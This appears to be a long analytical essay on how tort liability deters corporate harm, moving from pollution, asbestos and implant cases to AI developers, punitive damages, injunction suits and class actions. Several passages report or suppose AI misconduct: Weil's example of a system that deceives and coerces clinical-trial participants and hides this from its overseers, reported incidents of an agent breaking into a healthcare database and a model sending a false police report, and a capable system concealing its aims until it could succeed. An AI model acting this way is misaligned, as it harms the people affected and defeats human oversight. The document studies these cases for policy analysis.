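Shapira and Zingales studied only one company, which they chose partly because its size and good reputation made it an unlikely offender. The case shows how deterrence can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

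### Do companies pollute more when they can't be made to pay?

The Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* created something close to an experiment. Federal law can make companies pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million for the sites on the government's priority list. If a subsidiary can't pay, the government may try to collect from its parent company. Before the ruling, courts in some regions held a parent responsible if it controlled the subsidiary, or simply had the power to, while courts elsewhere required much more. The Supreme Court adopted a narrow rule for the whole country, under which a parent is responsible only if it ran the polluting site itself or abused its legal separation from the subsidiary, for example to commit fraud.

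Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling newly protected parent companies with plants in regions where courts already protected them. Their EPA data for 1994 to 2003 covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants that used the same chemicals and plants that had the same parent, so a change common to one company or one chemical would not distort the result.

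In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground. Akey and Appel found no significant change in the plants' output or employment, but the plants made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Such changes were already rare, at about 5 a year for every 100 chemicals a plant reported, so the drop was less than one change per 100 chemicals.

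The companies reported their own emissions, which is a weakness, though the EPA's penalties under this reporting scheme are for false reports, not high emissions. The pattern is also hard to explain without liability, because the increase was concentrated among the subsidiaries least able to pay, whose parents had the most to gain from the ruling. Shares in the most exposed parents also rose about 1% more than expected around the time the Supreme Court heard the case.

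If companies pollute more when their liability falls, that is good evidence that liability had been deterring them. The effect is modest, but the ruling removed only part of the threat. Subsidiaries still had to pay what they could, and other environmental rules still applied.

### Moving the danger to a smaller company

A large company can also reduce its expected liability by having another company do the dangerous work. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studied this for diseases that appear long after workers are exposed. By the time workers fall ill, a small employer may have closed or have little money. Changes to liability rules in the early 1970s made large companies more likely to have to pay, which gave them a reason to spin off hazardous work.

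Ringleb and Wiggins used a regression to study which industries small firms started up in across the United States between 1967 and 1980. They measured an industry's danger by how often its workers came into contact with proven or suspected carcinogens. According to *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997), Ringleb and Wiggins found that small firms entered the more dangerous industries at much higher rates after liability increased.

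That doesn't prove that large companies deliberately moved the work. Van 't Veld and colleagues offer another explanation. A small firm can go bankrupt after a serious accident, so it doesn't have to charge its customers for the full risk and can undercut a large competitor that would have to pay. Both may happen, and either way the work goes to companies with fewer assets to lose. Van 't Veld and colleagues also cite a later study that found more direct evidence of large companies giving up dangerous stages of production.

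The oil industry began to make similar arrangements in 1990, before the Oil Pollution Act became law that August and effectively removed dollar limits on liability for spills in US waters. Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would carry less oil to the United States in ships they owned or managed. Refiners began to avoid owning oil until it reached their plants. A Texas trader offered to own the oil during the voyage, and bear the risk of a spill that could cost billions, for at least 10 cents a barrel, or $100,000 for a cargo of one million barrels.

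Some shipowners prepared to put each tanker in a separate company, so that a claim over one ship could not reach the rest of the fleet. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of ocean-going tankers in US trade in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. The law can explain only part of this increase, because it had been in force for about a year by 1991.

Strict liability may reduce harm even if some companies avoid it. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, studied toxic spills in American states from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for cleanups rose from 27 to 40. States with serious spills are more likely to adopt strict liability, which can make a simple comparison misleading. After adjusting for this, they found that strict liability made spills less severe. They found no such benefit without the adjustment, so the result depends on how well they modelled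 states' decisions to adopt it. They also found signs that companies were leaving riskier work to smaller firms.

Their most extreme example is Kepone, a pesticide. In 1973, Allied Chemical stopped making it and hired Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Life Sciences filled its plant with Kepone dust and illegally discharged the chemical into the James River. The EPA fined it $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32, and it never paid.

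Some companies respond to liability by growing rather than shrinking. Gormley and Matsa (2010), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied companies whose workers had handled chemicals later identified as carcinogens. These companies tended to buy large, unrelated businesses that brought in cash. Their share prices fell when they announced the purchases, which suggests that managers were protecting their own jobs and shareholdings more than serving other shareholders. A larger company is better able to pay its victims, but buying an unrelated business does not make workplaces safer.

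### When suppliers left the medical implant market

Companies can also withdraw from an activity completely. That is desirable if the activity does more harm than good, but liability can drive companies out of useful markets too.

In 1990, Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had much more money. Around the same time, patients with silicone breast implants sued the companies that supplied the silicone. Large suppliers decided that selling materials for any kind of implant was too risky. They earned most of their revenue elsewhere, so leaving this market cost them little, but implant makers often had no easy substitute for the materials.

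Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on inventions by comparing US patents for implants with those for other medical devices, using applications filed between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, for which patenting might have declined simply because the products had failed. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. The gap grew as more suppliers withdrew.

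American companies' implant patents fell significantly even compared with those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. Patients might have lost confidence in implants generally, which would discourage inventors too, but that should have affected American and foreign companies alike. Regulators also approved fewer new implants, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall.

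In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later, although Galasso and Luo did not estimate precisely how much of the recovery was due to the exemption. They put the cost of the missing devices at at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure leaves out any injuries that more cautious companies may have prevented, so it doesn't show that liability made society worse off overall.

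Liability can also encourage innovation. Galasso and Luo review two earlier large studies, one of them their own, which found that higher liability led on average to more research spending or more patents. Companies facing lawsuits have a reason to invent safer products. Implants were unusual because the liability fell on suppliers who did not control the design and had little to gain by staying in the market.

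A later study is more relevant to whether lawsuits slow product releases. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched lawsuits with new products from leading medical device companies. Companies that had been sued became less likely to introduce new products, and so did others that sold the same type of device. They found no such decline for other types of device, and no slowdown in patenting. So the companies seem to have kept inventing but released less in the areas where they feared being sued. Whether this made patients safer depends on which products the companies held back.

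AI could have the same supply problem as implants. Galasso and Luo write that large AI suppliers may avoid the riskiest uses, particularly if their customers are small companies that would go bankrupt after an accident. For example, a developer might refuse to sell its model to medical start-ups, even ones that would use it well.

### Asbestos companies paid decades later

Liability eventually bankrupted many asbestos companies, but too late to protect the workers who first handled the material. Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral that builders and shipyards once used widely for insulation. Its fibres cause lung cancer and other fatal diseases, often decades after a person breathes them in.

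Asbestos companies were worried about lawsuits long before lawsuits ruined the industry. Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of large companies, describes a 1938 account by Anthony Lanza of the damage suits these companies faced in the late 1920s. Lanza was assistant medical director of Metropolitan Life, an insurer that had studied asbestos for several producers around 1930. He explained that liability had been wide open but had since been severely limited by workers' compensation laws, which give injured workers set benefits but generally stop them from suing their employer.

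Workers' compensation did not stop people from suing the manufacturers of products they had used while working for another company. In 1973, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who had started handling asbestos in 1936. Claims then multiplied. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and dozens of other companies followed.

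By then the chance of having to pay was close to 100%, and the damages were more than many companies could afford. But for a company that discounts at 10% a year, $1 billion due in 40 years is worth only about $22 million today. Executives who thought only about shareholders might have decided in the 1940s that expensive precautions weren't worth it, even if they foresaw the lawsuits.

Much of the loss fell on people who had not made those decisions. The bankruptcies eliminated an estimated 52,000 to 60,000 jobs, and employees with retirement accounts at the bankrupt companies lost an average of about a quarter of the savings in those accounts. Johns-Manville itself survived. It left bankruptcy in 1988, and a trust for asbestos victims became its main owner.

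American companies used much less asbestos after 1973. The Borel case probably contributed by showing manufacturers what each new exposure could cost them. But federal limits on exposure had just come into force, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline lawsuits caused.

### When is it cheaper to avoid liability than to be careful?

The studies support the basic assumption behind deterrence, that companies pay attention to what they may owe. They also show that being careful is one of several ways to owe less, and a company that considers only its own costs will choose the cheapest way.

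Suppose a company has an expected liability of $10 million. For $4 million, it could make its product safer and halve the chance of harm. For $2 million, it could keep fewer records and have its contractors take on more of the risk, which would halve the chance of having to pay. It could also do both. Its total costs would be:

| | Current damages | Damages doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Do neither | $10 million | $20 million |
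| Make the product safer | $9 million | $14 million |
| Avoid liability | $7 million | $12 million |
| Do both | $8.5 million | $11 million |

With current damages, the company avoids liability and leaves the product as it is. Avoiding liability halves its chance of paying, so making the product safer would save it only another $2.5 million, less than the $4 million cost. If damages double, the company makes the product safer and still avoids liability. But a court could get the same safety improvement without raising damages by stopping the company from avoiding liability, because making the product safer would then be the cheapest choice.

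Doubling damages doesn't always work. If the $2 million reduced the chance of paying by 80% instead of 50%, the company would still choose avoidance alone, because it would cost $6 million and doing both would cost $8 million.

An AI developer may be most tempted to avoid liability by testing less, since its own test results can help future plaintiffs. DuPont's executives had the same reason not to pay for their scientists' study. But a court may treat the lack of testing as careless, and the developer may release a model that embarrasses it or drives away customers.

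A frontier developer would find it harder to move its main work into a company with no assets to lose in a lawsuit. Training the most capable models costs billions of dollars, so any company that does it will have investors and valuable assets. But the developer could leave the riskiest uses to small companies that build products on its models, much as Allied Chemical left the making of Kepone to Life Sciences.

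## Can liability deter a harm too large to pay for?

A frontier developer has far more to lose in court than a small contractor, but its models might still do more harm than any company can pay for. Once damages exceed everything a company owns, a worse accident costs it nothing more. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this limit weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. A person with $30,000 loses $30,000 in an accident whether the damages are $30,000 or $100,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on safety.

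### The company counts only what it can lose

The formula for expected liability needs one change. Let *h* be the harm and *W* the company's reachable wealth, meaning what a court could actually collect from it. If damages equal the harm, then:

*L* = *p* × *q* × min(*h*, *W*)

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the reachable wealth. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, a precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%, and the company can pay at most $100 billion. Suppose also that victims always sue and win when the law entitles them to.

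| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | What the precaution saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's expected harm | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Company's expected liability under strict liability | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Company's expected liability under negligence | $1 billion | Nothing | $1 billion |

Under strict liability, the company will spend no more than $0.5 billion on a precaution that is worth $5 billion to everyone else. Higher damages would not raise that limit, because the company could already lose everything it has.

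Liability gives the company even less incentive to take precautions that would make a catastrophe smaller rather than less likely. If the company could limit the harm to $200 billion, society's expected loss would fall by $8 billion. But the company would owe more than it could pay either way, so it would save nothing.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that takes the required care owes nothing. Under strict liability, a $2 billion precaution would be worthwhile only for a company with at least $400 billion to lose, while under negligence $200 billion would be enough.

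That advantage depends on what courts count as careless. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a court asks whether a driver who hit someone was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. A court might similarly check that a developer ran the usual tests without asking if it should have held the model back. Victims would also have to identify a precaution that would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make the most capable systems reliably safe.

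Neither rule stops the company from releasing a system that society would be better off without. In the example, $5 billion of expected harm remains even after the precaution. If the release creates $3 billion of new value, society loses $2 billion on average. But the company expects to pay $0.5 billion under strict liability and nothing under negligence, so it goes ahead.

### What would a million deaths cost?

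Weil's example of a harm too large to pay for is an AI system that kills a million people. US regulators value a "statistical life" at about $10 million, according to the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024). A rule that removes a one-in-a-million risk of death from each of a million people prevents one death on average, and regulators count that as a benefit of about $10 million. At that value, a million deaths are a $10 trillion loss.

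Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, counting the shares it has promised to employees and others. Even if the victims' families could sell the whole company at that price, they would recover less than a fifth of the loss. After about 175,000 deaths, further deaths would add nothing to what Anthropic could lose. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses that a court could also reach, so they may have more to lose.

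Courts don't use the regulators' figure. In the interview with Filan, Weil says that in almost every state, damages for a death leave out the value of life to the person who died. They cover losses such as the victim's medical bills and the support the family would have received. Taken literally, these rules would put the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, though Weil doubts a court would award nothing. Awards can also be much higher than $10 million. The jury in the Benavides case awarded a dead woman's parents $59 million. But even at $1 million each, damages for a million deaths would total $1 trillion.

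Anthropic's amended registration statement of 10 November 2026 warns investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

### Who bears the loss?

Shareholders have limited liability. If a company owes more in damages than it can pay, a court can take the company's assets but normally can't make shareholders pay the rest from their own savings, so the most they can lose is the value of their shares. This protection lets people invest in a company without watching everything it does, and frontier developers could hardly have raised so much money without it. It also means shareholders receive all the profit if a risky release goes well and bear only part of the loss if it goes badly.

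Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", holding a shareholder, often a parent company, responsible for what the company owes. Shavell lists this as a possible remedy, since a parent with its own money at stake may insist on more care. Veil piercing would do little to deter a $10 trillion harm, because few parent companies have that much either. Shavell also considers criminal penalties, because people may fear prison even when their company has no more money to lose.

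A valuation is a poor guide to *W* because the event that creates the claims may also destroy much of that value. Most of a frontier developer's value is the profit that investors expect it to earn. After a catastrophe, customers might leave and governments might order the company to withdraw its models. Victims would then have to rely on its remaining cash and any proceeds from selling its computers and contracts, which other creditors would also be claiming.

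Even a judgment-proof company has a reason to prevent the accident, because the collapse would hurt its shareholders. Suppose an accident would reduce a $1.5 trillion company to $100 billion, and victims would then take the $100 billion. A precaution that halves a 1% chance of that accident is worth $7.5 billion to shareholders. Only $0.5 billion of this comes from liability, but the total is more than the $5 billion that the precaution is worth to everyone else.

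Even $7.5 billion would not justify a month's delay that cost the company 1% of its value, or $15 billion. A company that will be nearly worthless unless it releases soon has even less reason to wait, because its shareholders have little to lose by taking the risk.

### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen

If nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe, courts could award them beforehand. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that when an AI system does a small amount of harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the company should pay punitive damages for the larger risk it took. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) says the aim is to "pull forward" liability that courts could not enforce later. Polinsky and Shavell had already argued that punitive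 damages should make up for the times an injurer escapes liability, and Weil extends this argument to harm that hasn't occurred.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from the people in charge. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

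The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*, are:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for a court to make the company pay for.
- *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *C*ₜ is all the smaller, payable harm that the company should have expected to cause.
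- *E*ₚ measures how far preventing the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the larger risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If they cut the larger risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- *E*ₐ is the average of that measure across all the payable harm.

In the clinical trial, *N* is $2 billion, each participant suffers 1% of the payable harm, and all the injuries are alike, so *S* is $20 million.

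Those figures give the right incentive only if the system was certain to injure the participants. If the chance of injury was 10%, the company would pay $2 billion one time in ten, or $0.2 billion on average, for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The formula corrects for this when *C*ₜ is the *expected* payable harm, $1 million here instead of $10 million. Each participant would then receive $200 million, and the company would pay $20 billion in total. Courts could easily miss this correction, because Weil also suggests estimating *C*ₜ from the harm the system actually caused.

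### What would the law have to change?

US courts normally award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Weil would drop that requirement, so that a company could owe them even if it had been careful. He told Filan that courts are unlikely to agree. The theory Polinsky and Shavell published in 1998 would require the same change, and courts have not made it.

Weil also wants courts to treat training and deploying unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. He considers this a smaller request because the category already exists, but he expects courts to refuse unless someone persuades them that the risk is real. They would also have to accept that a harm was foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted exactly how an AI system would cause it.

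State legislatures could make all these changes and announce them before an accident happens, which courts can't do. They could also require developers to carry insurance, and direct part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety. But when legislatures change tort law they nearly always limit liability, as Weil admits. He hopes that once politicians start to consider banning the most capable models, making companies pay for the risks they take will look like the moderate choice.

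### What if there is no smaller accident first?

The proposal depends on companies expecting that a "warning shot", a small accident that reveals a larger risk, would probably come before a catastrophe. The threat can work even if no warning shot ever happens.

Punitive damages are also limited by *W*. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the most a company could pay if there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, but only up to ten times that amount if there are ten. The table applies this to a company that can pay $100 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so *N* is $10 billion. It leaves out the much smaller amount the company would expect to pay after the catastrophe.

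| Warning shots per catastrophe | Warning shots the company should expect | Punitive damages needed for each | What the company expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 10 | 0.1 | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 2 | 0.02 | $500 billion | $2 billion |

If there are two warning shots for every catastrophe, the company can pay only a fifth of each award, so it loses most of its incentive to be careful.

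Weil thinks warning shots are reasonably likely because an AI system may have no goal beyond finishing one task, and so no reason to avoid getting caught afterwards, or it may attempt something ambitious and fail. Events in 2026 support him. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits cites an AI agent that broke into an Australian government healthcare database and an AI model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

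These incidents show that current systems misbehave in ways people notice. Filan suggested to Weil that a more capable system might hide its aims until it could succeed. There would then be no earlier harm to sue over. Weil accepts that if companies have good reason to think such warning shots are unlikely, his proposal won't deter them and other policies will have to.

### Could developers prevent only the small accidents?

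A developer that fears punitive damages has an incentive to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits, whether or not doing so reduces the larger risk. It might train a model never to deceive patients in a clinical trial but do nothing about the model's tendency to deceive people when more is at stake. Weil told Filan that he worries about this too.

His formula partly addresses this problem. Suppose the company in the example has a 10% chance of a warning shot, for which it would pay $100 billion, and cuts that chance to 5% without changing the risk of catastrophe. Expected payable harm halves, so the formula doubles the award to $200 billion, and the company should still expect to pay $10 billion. The *E* terms also give the largest awards to people whose injuries the company could not have prevented without reducing the larger risk as well.

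But the company can pay only $100 billion, so a 5% chance of a $200 billion award has an expected cost to it of $5 billion. Hiding the symptom has saved it $5 billion without making anyone safer from the catastrophe. If it eliminates warning shots completely, it owes no punitive damages at all, as Weil recognises. His reply therefore works for companies that could pay the larger award, but a company with too little money to be deterred directly may not be able to pay it.

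### Can a jury estimate the chance of a catastrophe?

At $10 million a life, the deaths of all eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. If a jury decided that a system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, *N* would be $80 billion. At one in ten million, *N* would be $8 billion, and at one in 100,000 it would be $800 billion. Expert witnesses could argue for any of these probabilities, and the jury would have no data on past human extinctions to check them against.

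In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and vary widely. A company that can't predict what it will owe, or which precautions would reduce it, may find that spending on good lawyers brings a more reliable return than spending on safety research. Trout would rather have the government charge developers a fee based on expert surveys.

Weil replies that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, even if nobody writes it down. Regulators who require a safety test must believe that the risk justifies its cost, and they have to decide before the system has failed, whereas a jury decides afterwards and can learn from the failure. Weil suggests that technical evaluators help by testing whether a system could cause a particular catastrophe and how likely it would be to try. If there is a 2% chance that a system can cause a $1 trillion catastrophe,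 and a 1% chance that it would try and succeed if it can, that catastrophe adds $200 million to *N*. The total for all the catastrophes they examine would be a minimum, since they would miss some.

The jury would have to estimate the risk as it reasonably looked when the company released the system. That may be hard after weeks of hearing how the system deceived sick people.

Weil also argues that juries don't have to be accurate, as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction, because a company responds to what it expects to pay on average. This works for awards the company can afford, but for very large risks, unbiased errors weaken deterrence. Suppose the right award is $100 billion and juries are equally likely to choose $20 billion or $180 billion. The average award is correct, but a company that can pay at most $100 billion expects to pay only $60 billion.

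### How many times the harm can a court award?

The US Constitution limits punitive damages because it forbids states to take property without due process of law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a punitive award of $145 million, which was 145 times the compensatory damages. It declined to set a rigid limit but wrote that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. The acceptable ratio may be lower still where compensation is already substantial, according to *Are Constitutionally Excessive Punitive Damages Headed Back to the Supreme Court* (2021), an article from WLF, a legal group that opposes large awards.

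In Weil's clinical trial example, punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. If they were nine times the compensation, the company would pay $90 million, or 4.5% of the $2 billion risk. If Florida's usual limit of three times applied, it would pay $30 million.

The ruling does leave room for larger awards, because it compares punitive damages with the "harm, or potential harm, to the plaintiff". Some lower courts have used potential harm to justify such awards. *State Farm at Three*, a review of how courts applied the ruling, calls several of their interpretations dubious. Even a generous interpretation wouldn't help Weil much. If the catastrophe would certainly have killed a participant, a 0.2% chance of it gives that person an expected loss of $20,000, not $20 million.

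The rest of the $20 million is for risks to other people, which creates a second difficulty. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court struck down a $79.5 million award because it punished the company for harming people outside the case. According to a LexBlog summary of an article by the law professor Byron Stier, each plaintiff should get only a personal share of the total, since other victims can bring their own suits. In Weil's cases, however, the other people put at risk have no injury to sue over.

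Weil answers that some precedents support high multiples. He also argues that a statute could address part of the constitutional concern by giving companies advance notice of what they might owe. That seems right, but notice doesn't settle whether a plaintiff can collect for risks to everyone else. A legislature might do better to make the company pay the state a civil penalty for the risk, though the penalty would still have to comply with the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

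### Can a court stop a company before the harm?

An injunction, a court order to stop doing something, doesn't depend on how much the company can pay. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court for an injunction to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

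The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they challenge include developing AI that improves itself and AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, citing past incidents and possible future harm, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

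Much of the evidence in the complaint comes from the companies' own leaders. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Such statements make it hard for a company to argue that nobody could have foreseen a catastrophe. Using them in lawsuits may also lead executives to say less in public, much as DuPont's lawyers taught its staff what not to write down. However, securities law requires companies that sell shares to disclose serious risks.

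Two months before the nonprofits sued, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts that anyone could stop AI development in court before a disaster. One obstacle is that private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, and a catastrophe that hasn't happened hasn't caused such a loss. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so a court may accept theirs.

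The nonprofits would then have to persuade a judge that the danger is serious enough to justify stopping work on products that more than a billion people now use. The past incidents prove some harm, but much less than the catastrophe that would justify a complete halt. The judge could order better containment of AI agents, or decide that Congress and the state legislature should regulate the industry.

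If the nonprofits won, the order would apply to five rivals at once, so none of them would lose customers to the other four by obeying. Damages can't do this. In Weil's example, a company publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, which pushes OpenAI to rush out a system that hurts people. No court would plausibly hold the first company liable, though it made the harm more likely. But the order wouldn't bind developers outside the case, including those in China, and the five companies could lose ground to them.

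Florida made a narrower request in September 2026, when it asked the judge in its own suit to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in November. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. The motion may have contributed to the pause, but OpenAI was already dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack and had its own worries about GPT-6.1 Astra. The eight states that sued in October want a court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A judge may find these requests easier to grant than a freeze on the whole industry, because OpenAI could keep working if it met the conditions.

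## Can liability reach harm that is spread over millions of people?

A frontier developer that does $500 million of harm to ten million people can afford to pay for all of it, so its limited wealth, which weakens deterrence for a catastrophe, hardly matters here. The company avoids paying for most of the harm because few victims will make it pay, so *q* is low. When only some victims collect, *q* is in effect the share of the harm that the company should expect to pay for.

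### Ten million losses of $50

Suppose an AI agent will delete files on ten million people's computers, costing each person $50, unless its developer spends $20 million on more testing. Nobody would hire a lawyer over $50. If the victims can't combine their claims, the developer pays no damages and saves $20 million by skipping the tests.

A class action can cover all ten million, but many settlements pay only people who file a claim form, and most people don't. The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) examined 149 settlements. In those that required claims, the median share of notice recipients who filed one was 9%. The average was 4% when weighted toward larger settlements, and about 3% when the notices went mainly by email. A rate of 2% would be low but realistic.

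Some laws instead allow statutory damages, as in the Anthropic copyright case. The table assumes that the victims win and leaves out legal fees.

| | Victims receive | Share of the $500 million harm | Would the $20 million of testing save the company money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sues | Nothing | 0% | No |
| Class action, 2% claim $50 each | $10 million | 2% | No |
| Class action, everyone gets $50 automatically | $500 million | 100% | Yes |
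| Statutory damages of $500, 2% claim | $100 million | 20% | Yes |
| Statutory damages of $500, everyone paid | $5 billion | 1,000% | Yes |

If only 2% of the ten million people claim, Shavell's formula would set damages at $2,500 each, so the company would pay $500 million, which equals the total harm. But a legislature has to set the amount without knowing how many people will claim. If everyone collected $2,500, the company would pay $25 billion, or 50 times the harm.

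Paying people automatically avoids this guesswork. Public Citizen's *Federal Trade Commission issues staff report on class action notices* (2019) recommends it wherever possible, because most people cash a cheque that arrives. When the FTC mails refunds to known customers, 67% of them cash the cheque. At that rate, victims in the example would receive $335 million instead of $10 million. An AI company that bills its users should find it easy to refund them automatically, but it may have no contact details for people who don't use its product.

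### Users who have agreed not to sue together

Many ChatGPT users have given up the right to join a class action. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, send most disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. Users must bring their claims individually unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company hears them in batches of up to 50, so ten million claims would need at least 200,000 batches.

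The terms also cap what OpenAI owes a user at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is more, as far as the law allows. Someone who pays $20 a month and loses $5,000 by following bad advice might recover only $240.

Arbitration can be cheaper than going to court, and OpenAI lets users take individual claims to small-claims court instead. These options may help someone who lost $5,000, but hardly anyone will pursue a claim over $50. They also may not help people who use AI because they can't afford a lawyer. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) observes that when an AI legal service fails these people, they need the same expertise they couldn't pay for.

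Plaintiffs are testing how far these clauses reach. In May 2026 a user filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of letting third parties collect what people typed into ChatGPT. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, the plaintiff estimates that the class has millions of members, and statutory damages could be $5,000 per violation. If there were two million members with one violation each, damages would total $10 billion, so the arbitration clause could save OpenAI billions.

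Other companies may also try to use the arbitration clause. When ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft over its cloud computing deal with OpenAI, Microsoft accused them of trying to dodge the clause (Riley (2025), *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*). The subscribers replied that Microsoft had no right to force them into arbitration (Koenig (2026), *ChatGPT Users Say Microsoft Can't Duck Antitrust Suit*).

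State attorneys general never agreed to companies' terms of service, and they don't need a court's permission to represent a class. That makes them well placed to sue over deceptive advertising or the misuse of children's data, where each person's loss is small. But they have limited staff and may pursue only the most obvious violations. Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems gave only the attorney general the power to enforce it, so victims can't sue under that law even if the attorney general doesn't act.

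### One system, millions of different conversations

A class action can go ahead only if a judge decides that the members' claims are similar enough to hear together. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that AI can make this requirement easier or harder to meet. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of female employees partly because many managers had made the decisions the women challenged. If one algorithm had made those decisions, the women could have challenged its design together. Renters are now using a similar argument against RealPage and the landlords who use its software, which recommends rents for tens of millions of homes. The defendants reply that each landlord decided for itself whether to follow the recommendations.

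People misled by a chatbot are harder to group into a class action, because it tells each person something different and may answer the same question in two ways. A judge might have to read every conversation to find out who was misled. It is easier to form a class around something the developer did to everyone, such as copying their work to train the model.

Sometimes nobody can tell which people were harmed. In an example from *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation*, a brokerage's chatbot recommends to 5,000 customers products that earn the firm more money. An honest chatbot would have recommended them to only 4,000. Statistics can show that 1,000 customers were steered wrongly, but not which ones, so each customer has a 20% chance of being one of them. The usual rule requires each customer to prove that they were more likely than not harmed, so all 5,000 lose.

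A court could instead make the firm pay for 1,000 losses and divide the money among all 5,000 customers. If each wrongly steered customer lost $500, the firm would pay $500,000 and each customer would get $100. Four thousand people would be paid without having lost anything, and the real victims would recover only a fifth of their losses. But the firm would pay for all the harm it caused, which is what matters for deterrence. Judges have been reluctant to do this in toxic chemical cases, so it would probably take a new statute.

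### Which model did it?

Suppose a criminal cheats thousands of people with convincing emails written by an AI model. The victims have the emails, but several companies' models could have written them.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem before. Many companies sold the drug DES to pregnant women, some of whose daughters developed cancer years later. The daughters usually couldn't find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) considers this *market-share liability* for AI. According to a summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2024), it can help when it is unclear which AI company is liable.

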